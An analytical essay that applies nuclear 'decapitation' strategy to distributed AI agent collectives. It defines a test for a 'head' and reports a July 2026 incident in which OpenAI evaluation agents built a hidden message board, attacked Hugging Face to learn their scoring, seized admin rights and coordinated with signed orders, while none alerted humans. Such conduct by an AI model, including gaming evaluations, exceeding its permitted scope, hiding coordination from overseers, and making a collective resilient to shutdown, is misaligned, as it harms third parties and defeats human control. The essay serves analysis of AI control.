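# What counts as decapitation for a distributed AI agent or collective

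## What is a decapitation strike, and what would make something the head of a distributed AI?

A decapitation strike is an attack on whatever directs an opponent. The attacker hopes this will make the opponent's remaining forces useless, even if they are intact. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where it means attacking the people who can order retaliation, and the command posts and communications that would carry the order, before or instead of the missiles and bombers. In *The Three-Body Problem*, Edelman (2026) says such an attack on the United States would aim to kill the president and the designated successors, and to damage the command network badly enough to prevent a retaliatory strike. Edelman, a former US under secretary of defence, thinks this is probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively. He also thinks the danger has returned after some forty years,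 partly because China and Russia have both tested weapons that can destroy satellites.

The word could now also apply to a distributed AI actor, which is a group of running AI copies or agents that pursue a common task and that others can treat as one party in a conflict. Such groups can be large. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves on a shared message board. Anyone who wanted to stop or protect such a group would have to know whether it has a head. Even with human armies, where the answer seems obvious, nuclear planners had to work quite hard to say what the head was and exactly what would stop without it.

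### Why command looked weaker than the weapons

For most of the Cold War, American planners concentrated on weapons that could survive a surprise attack. They reasoned that if enough missiles survived, retaliation would follow, so nobody would attack. In "Nuclear Decapitation" (Foreign Policy, winter 1981–82), John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, argued that surviving weapons don't guarantee retaliation, because somebody with the authority still has to decide to fire and the order has to arrive.

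Surviving a decapitation strike takes more than keeping a president alive. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, divided a command system into four parts: command posts, sensors that detect an attack, communications links, and procedures for using this equipment. He wrote that leaders in a bunker would be helpless without a trained staff, communications terminals, displays from the warning sensors, and the codes for preparing orders.

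Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, wrote that individual weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack in fairly large numbers, but the organisations that managed them would not. Depending on the estimate, an attacker could disable the other side's command system with between 1 and 5 per cent of the nuclear weapons then in the inventories, and he thought 1 per cent would probably be enough.

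Other estimates from the time count different things. Horwood (1985), in *Don't Count on NORAD's Computers*, a review of two books on the subject, put the number of targets in the American system as low as 50, including telephone switching centres (the military leased commercial lines), the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command and a limited number of satellite-control centres. Grier, in another review, wrote of perhaps as few as 250 warheads. An attacker may aim several warheads at one target, so the two figures need not conflict, but both are informed guesses at best. The imbalance seems to have lasted. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, still thought it likely that the United States has only a few dozen critical command nodes, compared with hundreds of targets directly associated with its missiles, bombers and submarines.

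Airborne command posts also had to take off before a missile could hit them. The president's emergency command plane, a modified Boeing 747, was very hard to attack once in the air. But as Carter explained, its crew needed several minutes to board, bring the engines up to speed, taxi and take off, while a missile from a submarine just off the coast could arrive within ten minutes of launch. As one safeguard, the Air Force had kept a second kind of command plane, with a general on board, in the air at all times since 1961.

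Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that American command was too weak for an effective retaliatory strike, and that this weakness invited the Soviet Union to strike first.

Not everyone agreed. Davis (2019) writes in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s was that the system would assure massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike, though the retaliation might be less coherent, especially if the attack came as a surprise. Part of this dispute depends on facts that outsiders could not check. A 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Panic at the Pentagon*, reported that officials had classified a study by Blair for a congressional office so highly that he could no longer read it himself, and had then burned the copies.

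But part of the dispute is about what a strike has to stop to count as decapitation. Steinbruner was writing about managerial coherence, the ability to run the forces as one instrument, while Davis was writing about whether a devastating blow would come at all. An attack could destroy managerial coherence without preventing the blow. Blair's claim does conflict with Davis's, and the public record doesn't show which of them was right.

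Press also argues that how much command a state needs depends on its mission. A state that wants only to punish a nuclear attack has to be able to send one simple order to strike targets it chose in advance. A state that plans to use a few weapons to force an end to a conventional war has to follow the battlefield, keep count of its surviving weapons, plan limited strikes and still be able to negotiate afterwards. Its plans could therefore be ruined by damage that would hardly matter to a state that wants only to retaliate.

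The rules of a force matter too. In peacetime the overriding aim is to prevent anyone from firing a weapon without authorisation, which outside observers call negative control. Steinbruner pointed out that a military that kept these procedures unchanged in an advanced crisis would risk decisive defeat if it lost its central authorities. Militaries therefore have a competing aim, positive control, which is to ensure that authorised orders get through and people carry them out. A rule that nobody acts without the centre's order is a large part of what makes the centre worth attacking. Nuclear states have softened that rule by delegating authority and setting lines of succession, which makes their forces somewhat less safe.

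### The parts of a distributed AI actor

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers, often many billions. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto suitable computers. A thousand copies, called instances, can run from the same weights at once. They start out the same, but each has its own context (the text it is currently working from) and its own memory, so after an hour of different work they hold different information.

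A principal is a person or organisation that an AI actor works for and whose instructions it should follow, such as a freight company or the manager there who sets the budget. An orchestrator is the process or agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It may be an ordinary program or another copy of the same model with different instructions. The shared plan is the record of goals, assignments and progress that the copies all read and write. It could be a database, a folder of text files or a message board.

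A signing key is a secret number paired with a public one. Software combines the secret number with a message to produce a signature. Anyone who has the public number can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot feasibly work out the secret number. If a bank pays out on any order with a valid signature, whoever holds the key can order payments.

Nuclear forces have an older arrangement for the same purpose, described in *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020). A duty officer reads the president a sequence of letters, and the president proves his or her identity by giving the matching response from a laminated card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends an unlock code to the launch crews, who compare it with codes in their own safes.

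Each of these parts does a different job:

| Candidate head | Function | Rough nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Sets the goals, and can change or end them | The president |
| Signing keys | Prove that an order, update or payment is authorised | Authentication and unlock codes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinates: divides the work, combines the results | A command post and its staff |
| Shared plan | Serves as memory: who is doing what, and how far they have got | The war plan |
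| Weights | Supply the copies' competence and dispositions | None |

The analogy fails in the last row, because missile crews are separate people and no attacker could change how they all think by altering one file. Something like that is possible with copies, because the weights shape what a copy can do and how it tends to behave, including whose instructions it follows and what it refuses.

### A test for a head

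Since the five candidates do different jobs, asking which of them is *the* head gets nowhere. The Cold War dispute suggests that one should first name a capability and a deadline. Let C be the capability and W the period that matters. Let R be the replacement time: how long the surviving parts need to restore what a lost component did. Then:

> A component is a head for C over W if its loss alone stops C and R is greater than W.

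Suppose the freight company runs 300 copies to bid for shipping space. Each copy watches one route, and an orchestrator combines their reports and places the bids. If the orchestrator crashes, bidding stops for the 30 seconds it takes to start a new one. In a ten-second auction, R (30 seconds) is longer than W (10 seconds), so the orchestrator is a head. An attacker who kills it as the auction opens shuts the company out, even though all 300 copies are still running.

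If the same fleet runs a week-long campaign of negotiations, the company loses only about 0.005 per cent of its 604,800 seconds to the same crash, so the orchestrator is not a head for that purpose.

The week-long campaign can still have a head in two cases. First, the week may contain a single ten-second auction on which everything else depends. W is ten seconds for that step, and an attacker who knows the schedule will wait for it. Second, the attacker may be able to kill each new orchestrator as it starts. A component counts as a replacement only if it stays up long enough to do the job, so R is then as long as the attack.

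In nuclear war, the effect of losing command also depends on how soon orders are needed. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, by Carter's figures, so a president has less than that to launch American missiles from their silos before the warheads land. Missile submarines can stay hidden, and Carter noted that they would not need rapid communications to do their job. An hour without orders could therefore defeat a plan to launch from silos but only delay a launch from submarines. Press adds that an attacker may want only that delay, using some weapons to slow the command system while others destroy the missiles.

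This also explains why one proposed remedy is to delay retaliation. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair recommended improvements for prompt retaliation in the near term, but his long-term goal was to delay a retaliatory strike by at least 24 hours. Davis likewise suggests planning on a response that could wait for many hours. Waiting lengthens W, which gives survivors time to fill a gap in command that would have been fatal within half an hour, although it doesn't protect any command post from a missile.

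Losing any one of Horwood's 50 targets might stop very little, but one can treat the whole set as a single "component" if it is small compared with what its loss disables. Without that limit on size, the idea would be empty, because all 300 copies together would also count as a component whose loss stops everything. Steinbruner's figure of 1 to 5 per cent is interesting because it compares the effort of the strike with the size of the force that the strike makes useless.

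With these qualifications, an actor can easily have several heads at once. Suppose the freight company's bank takes two days to register a new signing key. If the company loses its key, bidding continues but nobody can pay a deposit due tomorrow, so the key is a head for payments over a day. If only the manager may change the budget, and a deputy needs ten hours to get the same authority, the manager is a head for any budget change needed this afternoon. An attacker who wanted to stop the bids, the payments and the budget changes would need three different strikes.

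An actor can also have no head for a given purpose. If every copy holds the current plan and any of them can take over the bidding within two seconds, no single copy is a head for the ten-second auction. The same fleet may still have a head for payments. Copies that each work alone have no head for coordination, because there is no coordination to stop.

### Destroying, isolating and capturing a head

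So far the lost component has been gone, but an attacker can also isolate a head instead of destroying it. Blair (2014) wrote in *Mad Fiction* that an attack could leave each superpower's key decision makers "killed or cut off" from their nuclear forces. A head that is cut off still works, but its orders do not arrive.

Killing the commanders and blocking their messages can be hard to tell apart at the receiving end, since no orders arrive in either case. As Carter describes it, American bombers warned of an attack would take off, fly north to assigned positions and circle there until an order came. If none came, they would return to their bases. Blocking the order would have stopped the bombers' part of the retaliation as surely as killing everyone who could send it. Paul Bracken, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), calls this weakness in communications a prime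 target that nobody admits to at the strategic level. For an AI actor, the equivalent can be as ordinary as a blocked network connection or a suspended account. The orchestrator is still running, but the copies receive nothing from it.

Replacing a destroyed component takes as long as rebuilding it or installing another. An isolated component, however, returns as soon as someone restores its link, possibly after the other components have already replaced it.

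Capture means taking over a head and issuing orders through it. Blair's 2014 essay gives an example from the 1990s, when a classified Pentagon investigation found a gap in the network that carried launch orders to Trident missile submarines in the Atlantic. Hackers could have seized the main radio transmission site and operated it remotely. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The crews of the land-based Minuteman missiles got no such change, because a delay might have meant losing their missiles in a surprise attack. Checking an order takes time, so a shorter W allows less checking.

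Capture may be unlikely in the nuclear case. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jon Lindsay grants that most nuclear states have some ability to attack command networks through computers, but he thinks remote access to such a network and covert control over it are extremely difficult to get. The Navy's gap shows that a way in can exist, though investigators found it before anyone is known to have used it.

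The test for a head fits capture less well than it fits destruction or isolation. When an attacker destroys or isolates a head, C stops, and the owner will usually notice. When an attacker captures one, C continues for someone else's benefit, and replacement cannot begin until someone notices the capture. Even then, it may be slow. Blair and colleagues examined how to withdraw unlock codes after a president has released them. Changing the codes at the land-based missile bases often takes a full day. It takes longer for submarines, because some need days or even weeks to return to port, and until the codes are changed their crews could launch without a new order. A company that has lost control of a signing key has a similar problem with every bank and server that still accepts the old key.

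Spares help against destruction and isolation, but they can make hijacking easier. If two transmitters can both send valid launch orders, neither is a head for sending them, because the other can replace it immediately. But a hacker who gets into either one can send an order, so the second transmitter gives the hacker another way in.

The choice of method also affects whether anyone can order a stop. American military leaders had suggested that the United States might attack the Soviet leadership, and Carter asked who would then be available to cooperate in ending the war. The ability to stop is itself a capability, and it can have its own head. If the freight company's manager is the only person who can call off the campaign and an attacker removes the manager, the 300 copies will keep bidding under the last budget they received.

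## What happened when a real collective of AI agents lost its message board, its coordinators and its access?

In July 2026, a real group of AI agents went through several losses like those in the invented freight company example. Within about three weeks it lost its message board, its leading coordinators, its access to the company it was attacking and finally the model that most of its members ran on. Nobody designed this as an experiment, and some of the losses came at the same moment, so their effects are hard to separate. But the agents wrote nearly everything down, so investigators could often see who took over from whom.

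### How the agents became a group

OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had one task from a test called ExploitGym, which was to break into a given program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, starting on 7 July, and each was supposed to work alone.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They all installed software from the same internal server, a package store called Artifactory, and they found that they could use it as a message board by creating folders whose names other agents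 could read.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

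The agents attacked it mostly to find out how OpenAI would score their tests. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted their flags immediately, and the campaign gained them nothing.

Whether 1,200 agents with different tasks count as one actor is debatable. They shared the aim of fooling the scorer, and they divided the work. They also looked like one party from outside. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents these were, describes a single autonomous system working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated virtual computers). The group therefore loosely fits the definition of a distributed AI actor, though OpenAI called the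 swarm less than perfectly coherent and quoted one agent's complaint that another was blocking its queue and had ignored requests to pause.

Nobody appointed a leader. Some agents handed out assignments and others accepted them. Over time, agents began to post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to let them proceed, and VETO to forbid something, and an "owner" looked after a shared file or project. Agents didn't have to be coordinators to use these conventions. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it.

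### What the investigators could see

METR worked from about 1.2 million board entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators tried to match 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and found a definite or likely author for 99. But some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

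The three investigators had six days, too little time to read all this material, so AI agents did most of the reading. These AI analysts ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR warned that they may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities", which could make the agents under investigation look better organised than they were. The investigators also had to reconstruct the time of each action, and their estimates were usually accurate to within minutes but sometimes wrong by hours. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some output that agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI removed some details before publication, including the size of the agents' budgets.

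The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. The main source for later events is OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, 26 August.

### The first board

Other agents had a message board before the July one. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by late June they were using the store to exchange techniques and credentials. On 4 July the traffic caused an outage. OpenAI took the store offline the next day and replaced it with a rebuilt one early on 6 July.

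The rebuild erased every message on the board, which was the group's shared record. OpenAI describes this as a side effect, because the people leading the response did not yet understand what the board was or why it mattered.

OpenAI approved a restart of the tests on 7 July, and the first agents in METR's data began running at about 21:00 UTC that day. The first new message in OpenAI's log was posted at 16:01 on 8 July. The main board began at about 23:00, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help with an impossible task. It did not know that other agents had started a board hours earlier. Three hours after its message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times.

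The replacement time was almost 63 hours, measured from the rebuild to the first new message. For much of that time, OpenAI had paused many of its tests, so there were fewer agents around to build anything. Measured from the restart, the replacement time was about 19 hours.

Both figures measure how long it took to get a replacement board. The old contents did not return, so the new agents had to work out again whatever they needed. The first board was not a head if the capability in question is exchanging messages at some point that week, but it may well have been one if the capability is continuing June's projects. METR saw only one transcript from before the reset, so it is hard to say how much the agents lost.

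The agents that built the second board had probably never read the first, but they may still have learned from it the habit of improvising message channels. OpenAI notes that the internal model behind most of the July agents had been in training while the first board existed, and it found that training had rewarded agents for improvising such channels.

The second board also preserved information that agents lost from their own memory. An agent's container (the virtual computer it worked in) occasionally reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board intact. METR found one agent reasoning about messages that it had evidently written but could not remember sending. Some agents therefore began to back up their notes on the board.

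### The night of 12 July

The attack on Hugging Face grew quickly on 11 July. Early that morning an agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of others left their own projects to join. At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of the servers, and it soon became one of the main coordinators. When it asked the swarm to hold while it prepared the next step, other agents reasoned that they should wait for a GO.

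At around 01:30 on 12 July, JAN183411 and a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time. JAN183411 had been a leading coordinator for less than ten hours. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol identify the attack's most important coordinators, and all eleven were gone by early on 12 July.

METR does not know why the agents stopped. They came from at least two batches with different start times, and the investigators saw no discussion of many budgets running out together. The investigators therefore think an external process killed the agents unexpectedly, though they did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

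Activity then fell. A web article, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, relays Hugging Face's count of the attackers' actions on each day:

| Day | Actions | Main change that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | First full day of the main board |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
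| 12 July | 3,892 | Coordinators and many others stop at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts off access |

The count halved on 12 July, but the attack continued, and some of its most serious steps were still to come. According to OpenAI's log, agents spent that day collecting credentials from Hugging Face machines in four cloud regions and copying a private dataset of 731 megabytes. Shortly before 23:00, they got into Hugging Face's internal network. At 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the coordinators had stopped, the agents were copying the company's source code.

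So the collective did not need its eleven coordinators to continue the attack over the next day, and for that purpose they were not its head. Ordinary agents stopped too, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, since losing them should only have made the attack harder to continue. However, the coordinators had left behind stolen credentials, working tools, and a division of the attack into what the agents called lanes, so the survivors may have been finishing work already laid out for them. An attack that needed a new plan that morning might have stalled.

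### Why did activity fall?

Many ordinary agents stopped when the coordinators were lost, and fewer agents do less work whoever leads them. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether losing the coordinators caused the drop.

According to METR, activity also dropped partly because the attack produced no useful results. The agents had gone into Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. One of the busiest organisers on the board had hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the tests, but it seemed to lose interest after the agents it sent to look found no link.

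About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents running on one model are quicker to follow or replace a coordinator, the survivors' behaviour would depend on the proportion of each model left among them.

The list of eleven is probably also biased toward agents that began coordinating early. The attack peaked on 11 July, so an agent that only began to coordinate on 13 July had little chance of ranking among the most important. This makes it a little less striking that all eleven had gone by 12 July.

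A proper test would have stopped only the eleven. For comparison, it would also have stopped eleven ordinary agents in a similar group.

Evidence from earlier in the week about how much coordinators mattered is limited and mixed. In one project, agents that were about to finish left small scripts to report how OpenAI scored them. METR found that the project largely stopped after the morning of 9 July and revived when a coordinator gave it new owners. But of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour for joining, only 25 gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason. An AI classifier produced that figure, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. If it is roughly right, most agents did not need an order to join, and coordinators mattered more for keeping a neglected project going.

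### Losing access, and then the model

On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a Modal customer's computing environment that they had been using as a base. One agent assumed that a server was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its route no longer worked.

No meaningful attack on Hugging Face followed. If the test is applied literally, access looks like a head for attacking that company, although few agents were left by then and access doesn't direct anything. The defenders could remove access without knowing who was leading the agents, or whether anyone was.

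The mass stop did not end the group's other activities. More than a day later, some agents were still taking orders from a coordinator as they tried to take over OpenAI's package store. According to OpenAI, they had a working method by 03:06 on 13 July but waited for a coordinator's signal. They used the method at 08:46 and gained administrator rights.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July a different internal model, in a separate test run, found signing-key material the agents had left in the store and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. Nobody had chosen this model as a successor or handed anything over to it. It gained administrator power because the material was stored where it could read it.

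An alert that day finally led OpenAI to the agents. It began stopping the tests within hours. On 20 July it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. A week later it added that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it.

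According to the technical report, staff believed by 23 July that they had shut down every use of that family of models and locked away the weights. They then found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Even on its own computers, the owner needed ten days from the alert to find them all. The shutdowns did not reach every model that had taken part, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a public product and stayed in use. The attack on Hugging Face had ended ten days before the first shutdowns were complete, so the loss of the weights cannot explain why it ended.

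### Three successions

The clearest handover happened on 9 July, about ten hours after the main board began. A new agent announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget, so it could run for far longer, and asked for the older agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and posted its findings as a compressed file, split over several messages.

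The successor used the notes to skip checks that PHASEONE10841 had already made, and then began to organise others. METR estimates that the successor sent close to 20 per cent of all assignments on the board that day. Its share fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other large coordinators became more active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor.

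PHASEONE10841's good notes saved its successor as leader time, but they also contained a mistake. PHASEONE10841 wrongly told its successor that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its flag, and the successor built most of its programme on that belief.

This was a planned handover, and the older agent was still running experiments hours later. It shows that one agent can pick up another's work from written notes, but it gives very little evidence of how long a group needs to recover after a leader vanishes without warning.

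The second case comes closer to that. A small team had built a modified version of one of the test programs and put it in a shared cache, hoping the test system would load it. One agent, B, owned the file and was the only one supposed to write to it. The file then disappeared, and B did not answer.

Another member, D, had a copy. While it waited, it checked that the copy worked and considered whether breaking the one-writer rule would be worse than having no file. It found a precedent in an agent called C, which had once waited and then made an emergency replacement. D announced a countdown and, when no one vetoed the plan, uploaded its copy.

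B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and posted that it would pause its writes and monitor the file, so it seems to have accepted the change. If B had uploaded its own version instead, the file could have had two owners overwriting each other, a fault engineers call split brain.

D's method worked because B gave way and the others had a fair chance to object, neither of which is guaranteed. METR also describes an agent that put a riskier proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived. Silence after 40 seconds is weak evidence that anyone agreed, or had even read the message. Leader election, the problem of choosing a replacement safely when members may be slow or cut off, is well studied in computing.

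The third episode concerns how agents could tell whose orders they were reading, since anyone could post on the board under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two handles, posted as another agent and set off an action nobody had intended. At 07:33, an agent called CDA23 published a public key and announced that future GO orders would need a signature.

CDA23 was an important coordinator that day, mainly in the work against the package store and perhaps also in what was left of the Hugging Face attack. It became prominent about 30 hours after the mass stop, but that doesn't show that it succeeded the eleven. It may have been leading separate work, and a case of mistaken identity, rather than a gap in the leadership, prompted the signatures.

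The idea spread fast, and at least 19 agents had published keys by 09:51. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from CDA23. Several agents verified signatures before acting, but at least one appears to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

The scheme had no root of trust, meaning that nothing outside it vouched for the first key. A valid signature proved that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name CDA23, but not that CDA23 had any right to give orders or was the agent others had dealt with under that name the day before. An intruder who registered a new name and behaved like a helpful coordinator would have had equally valid signatures.

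### Were these agents "rogue"?

The two OpenAI models were arguably trying to do what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test and, in its technical report, called their actions a byproduct of attempts to solve it. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, wrote instead that they had "gone rogue".

METR sampled 100 of the agents that joined the attack, and 97 of them sought information about the scorer or access to it. They don't seem to have been trying to escape or stay alive. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results might help the others.

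But an assigned goal does not authorise every way of reaching it. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many of them knew they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the user had authorised attacks on the target server but not on Hugging Face. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. "Rogue" is a fair description if it means only that the agents were acting outside their instructions and beyond anyone's control, but it is misleading if it suggests that they had replaced OpenAI's goal with one of their own.

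The objection also limits what we can learn about decapitation from the incident. These agents wanted to pass a test, and as far as anyone knows nobody was targeting their coordinators. A group that expected such an attack could prepare spare coordinators and issue keys in advance, and might recover faster than this one did. But it would also face an opponent who kept attacking the replacements.

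## Are the humans it acts for the head?

The July agents had human principals at OpenAI throughout, but they attacked Hugging Face for days without asking those people for anything, so the attack clearly didn't need the humans as a head to continue. The humans mattered more for ending it. No agent had the authority to promise Hugging Face that the others would stop, but OpenAI could make them stop once it had found them.

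### What would stop without them?

The argument for calling the principals the head is that they set the goal, which the copies can't do for themselves. The freight company's 300 copies can work out how to win an auction, but the manager decides whether the company buys shipping space at all, and she can change her mind. If the copies changed that goal on their own, they would no longer be acting for the company.

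The copies also get their authority from outside. A bank accepts their payments and a shipping line accepts their bids because they act for a company that can own money, sign contracts and be sued for its debts. Similarly, under common law, a human agent's authority usually ends when the principal dies, even though the agent can still negotiate. Settling a bidding war depends on the same authority, because a rival needs someone whose promise will bind all 300 copies, now and in the future.

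However, none of this requires the manager to be present. If she has told the copies to bid up to a fixed budget until Friday, they can do so whether she is asleep, in prison or dead. The principal may also be an organisation, which can outlive any of its members. If the manager dies, the company is still the principal, and its directors can appoint a replacement.

So until Friday the manager isn't a head for bidding, although she may still be one for changing the budget. Standing instructions let the copies work longer without her, but they also go out of date. If the company's main customer cancels on Tuesday, the copies may spend three more days buying space that nobody wants.

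### Five ways to remove a principal

If an attacker targets the manager, killing her leaves the company in the clearest position. She will never send another order, so a rule that gives her powers to a deputy when she dies clearly applies, and the deputy has no rival.

Detention is harder to handle than death because the manager is alive and, on paper, still in charge, so a rule that covers only death doesn't apply. If the company replaces her anyway and she then gets out, two people may claim the right to instruct the copies.

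Someone who coerces her gains much more. The orders come from the right person with the right credentials, but she doesn't mean them. This is capture, so having a deputy doesn't help. The company could require a second person to approve large changes, or wait a day before acting on them, but either rule would also slow down legitimate changes.

An impersonator only needs to forge the manager's orders, which depends largely on access to the signing keys. The manager herself is untouched and can still object, so the first sign of trouble may be two contradictory orders.

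An attacker can also cut her off from the copies. If the link fails for half the fleet, 150 copies get a new budget while the other 150 keep the old one. It's also dangerous to treat her silence as a sign that she is gone. If the copies accept the deputy's orders after an hour without hearing from her, an attacker who prefers the deputy only has to block her messages for an hour.

### How nuclear states protected the human head

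Nuclear states have the same trouble interpreting silence, and they have tried several remedies.

Under American law, the president's successors are, in order, the vice president, the speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet. Most of them work in Washington, so one attack could kill many of them. Edelman describes an exercise in March 1982 in which Ronald Reagan watched red dots marking Soviet strikes cover a map of the United States. That September Reagan approved a plan to group cabinet secretaries with experienced officials and, in a crisis, send several of these teams to secret locations. If only one team survived, its secretary could become president and govern with the officials' help.

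Succession preserves the most, because a successor can do whatever the president could, including call off a war. But everyone else has to know who the successor is. After a gunman wounded Reagan in March 1981, the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although three people were ahead of him in the line of succession.

Delegating authority in advance is faster. Harry Truman had reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself, for fear of what he called "some dashing lieutenant colonel", but Dwight Eisenhower came to think that some uses couldn't wait for a president. By Edelman's account, the first such order went to five senior commanders by the end of 1956. It covered air defence, where crews would have to fire nuclear missiles at Soviet bombers as soon as they confirmed a hostile act. A later order let commanders retaliate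 if a Soviet attack had cut them off from the president. Officials needed almost the rest of Eisenhower's presidency to write the detailed instructions, partly because the State Department worried about how allies would react. John F. Kennedy denied having delegated this authority, but the orders remained in effect, and Lyndon Johnson reaffirmed them in 1964.

Orders like these preserve the ability to retaliate, and a human still judges whether it is time to do so. They don't preserve a single national policy, because commanders may judge differently. Press adds that spreading the ability to launch beyond the top leaders raises the danger of unauthorised use.

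Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" by hand to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. The letters are kept in safes, and a commander may open one only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the designated deputy. The options probably include retaliating, holding back, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

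The letter preserves a goal, which may be restraint. But its author can't know who will attack, why, or whether a ceasefire will have begun by the time a commander reads it.

The Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, preserved the ability to send a launch order after a nuclear attack. As the journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff went dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union didn't adopt it.

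Because Perimeter required explosions as well as silence, nobody could set it off just by cutting a cable. It may also have made a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who doubted a warning could switch on Perimeter and wait. But it could only pass on an order to fire.

A company could use each of these arrangements for its AI agents. The freight company could name a deputy, let every copy spend a small sum on its own judgement, or leave sealed instructions in case the manager disappears. It could also have a program send a prepared order when two or three independent signs suggest she is gone. Only the deputy would have the manager's full authority to deal with something nobody had foreseen.

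### Does removing leaders stop armed groups?

No decapitation strike has tested these nuclear arrangements. But states have killed or captured hundreds of leaders of armed groups, and three large studies reach conflicting conclusions about the effects.

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, published the best-known sceptical study, *When Heads Roll*, in 2009. She examined 298 incidents from 1945 onwards in which a state targeted a leader, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Price and Johnston disputed her conclusion in 2012. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, looked at how long groups lasted, and Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared attempts that removed a leader with attempts that failed.

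| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Groups that lost leaders and groups that didn't | 53 per cent of the first kind collapsed, and 70 per cent of the second |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups with 204 removals, 1970–2008 | Risk of ending with and without the loss of a leader | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times likelier to end |
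| Johnston | 118 attempts, 46 of them successful, in 90 campaigns against insurgents, 1975–2003 | Successful and failed attempts | A success made the campaign 27 percentage points likelier to end that year |

*Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (The Dish, 2011) reports percentages from Jordan that seem to suggest that losing a leader helps a group survive. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), she also warned that surviving groups may become more lethal as younger and more radical leaders take over.

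But raw percentages can mislead. A group that lasts thirty years has far more chances to lose a leader than one that falls apart after a year, so the groups that lost leaders will include many that were durable anyway. The percentages also change with the sample. In Price's data, 71 per cent of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008 (93 of 131), compared with 58 per cent of the others (44 of 76), the opposite of Jordan's pattern.

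Price dealt with the timing problem by using a survival model, which medical researchers also use to compare treatments. In a simplified form, it is:

> h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

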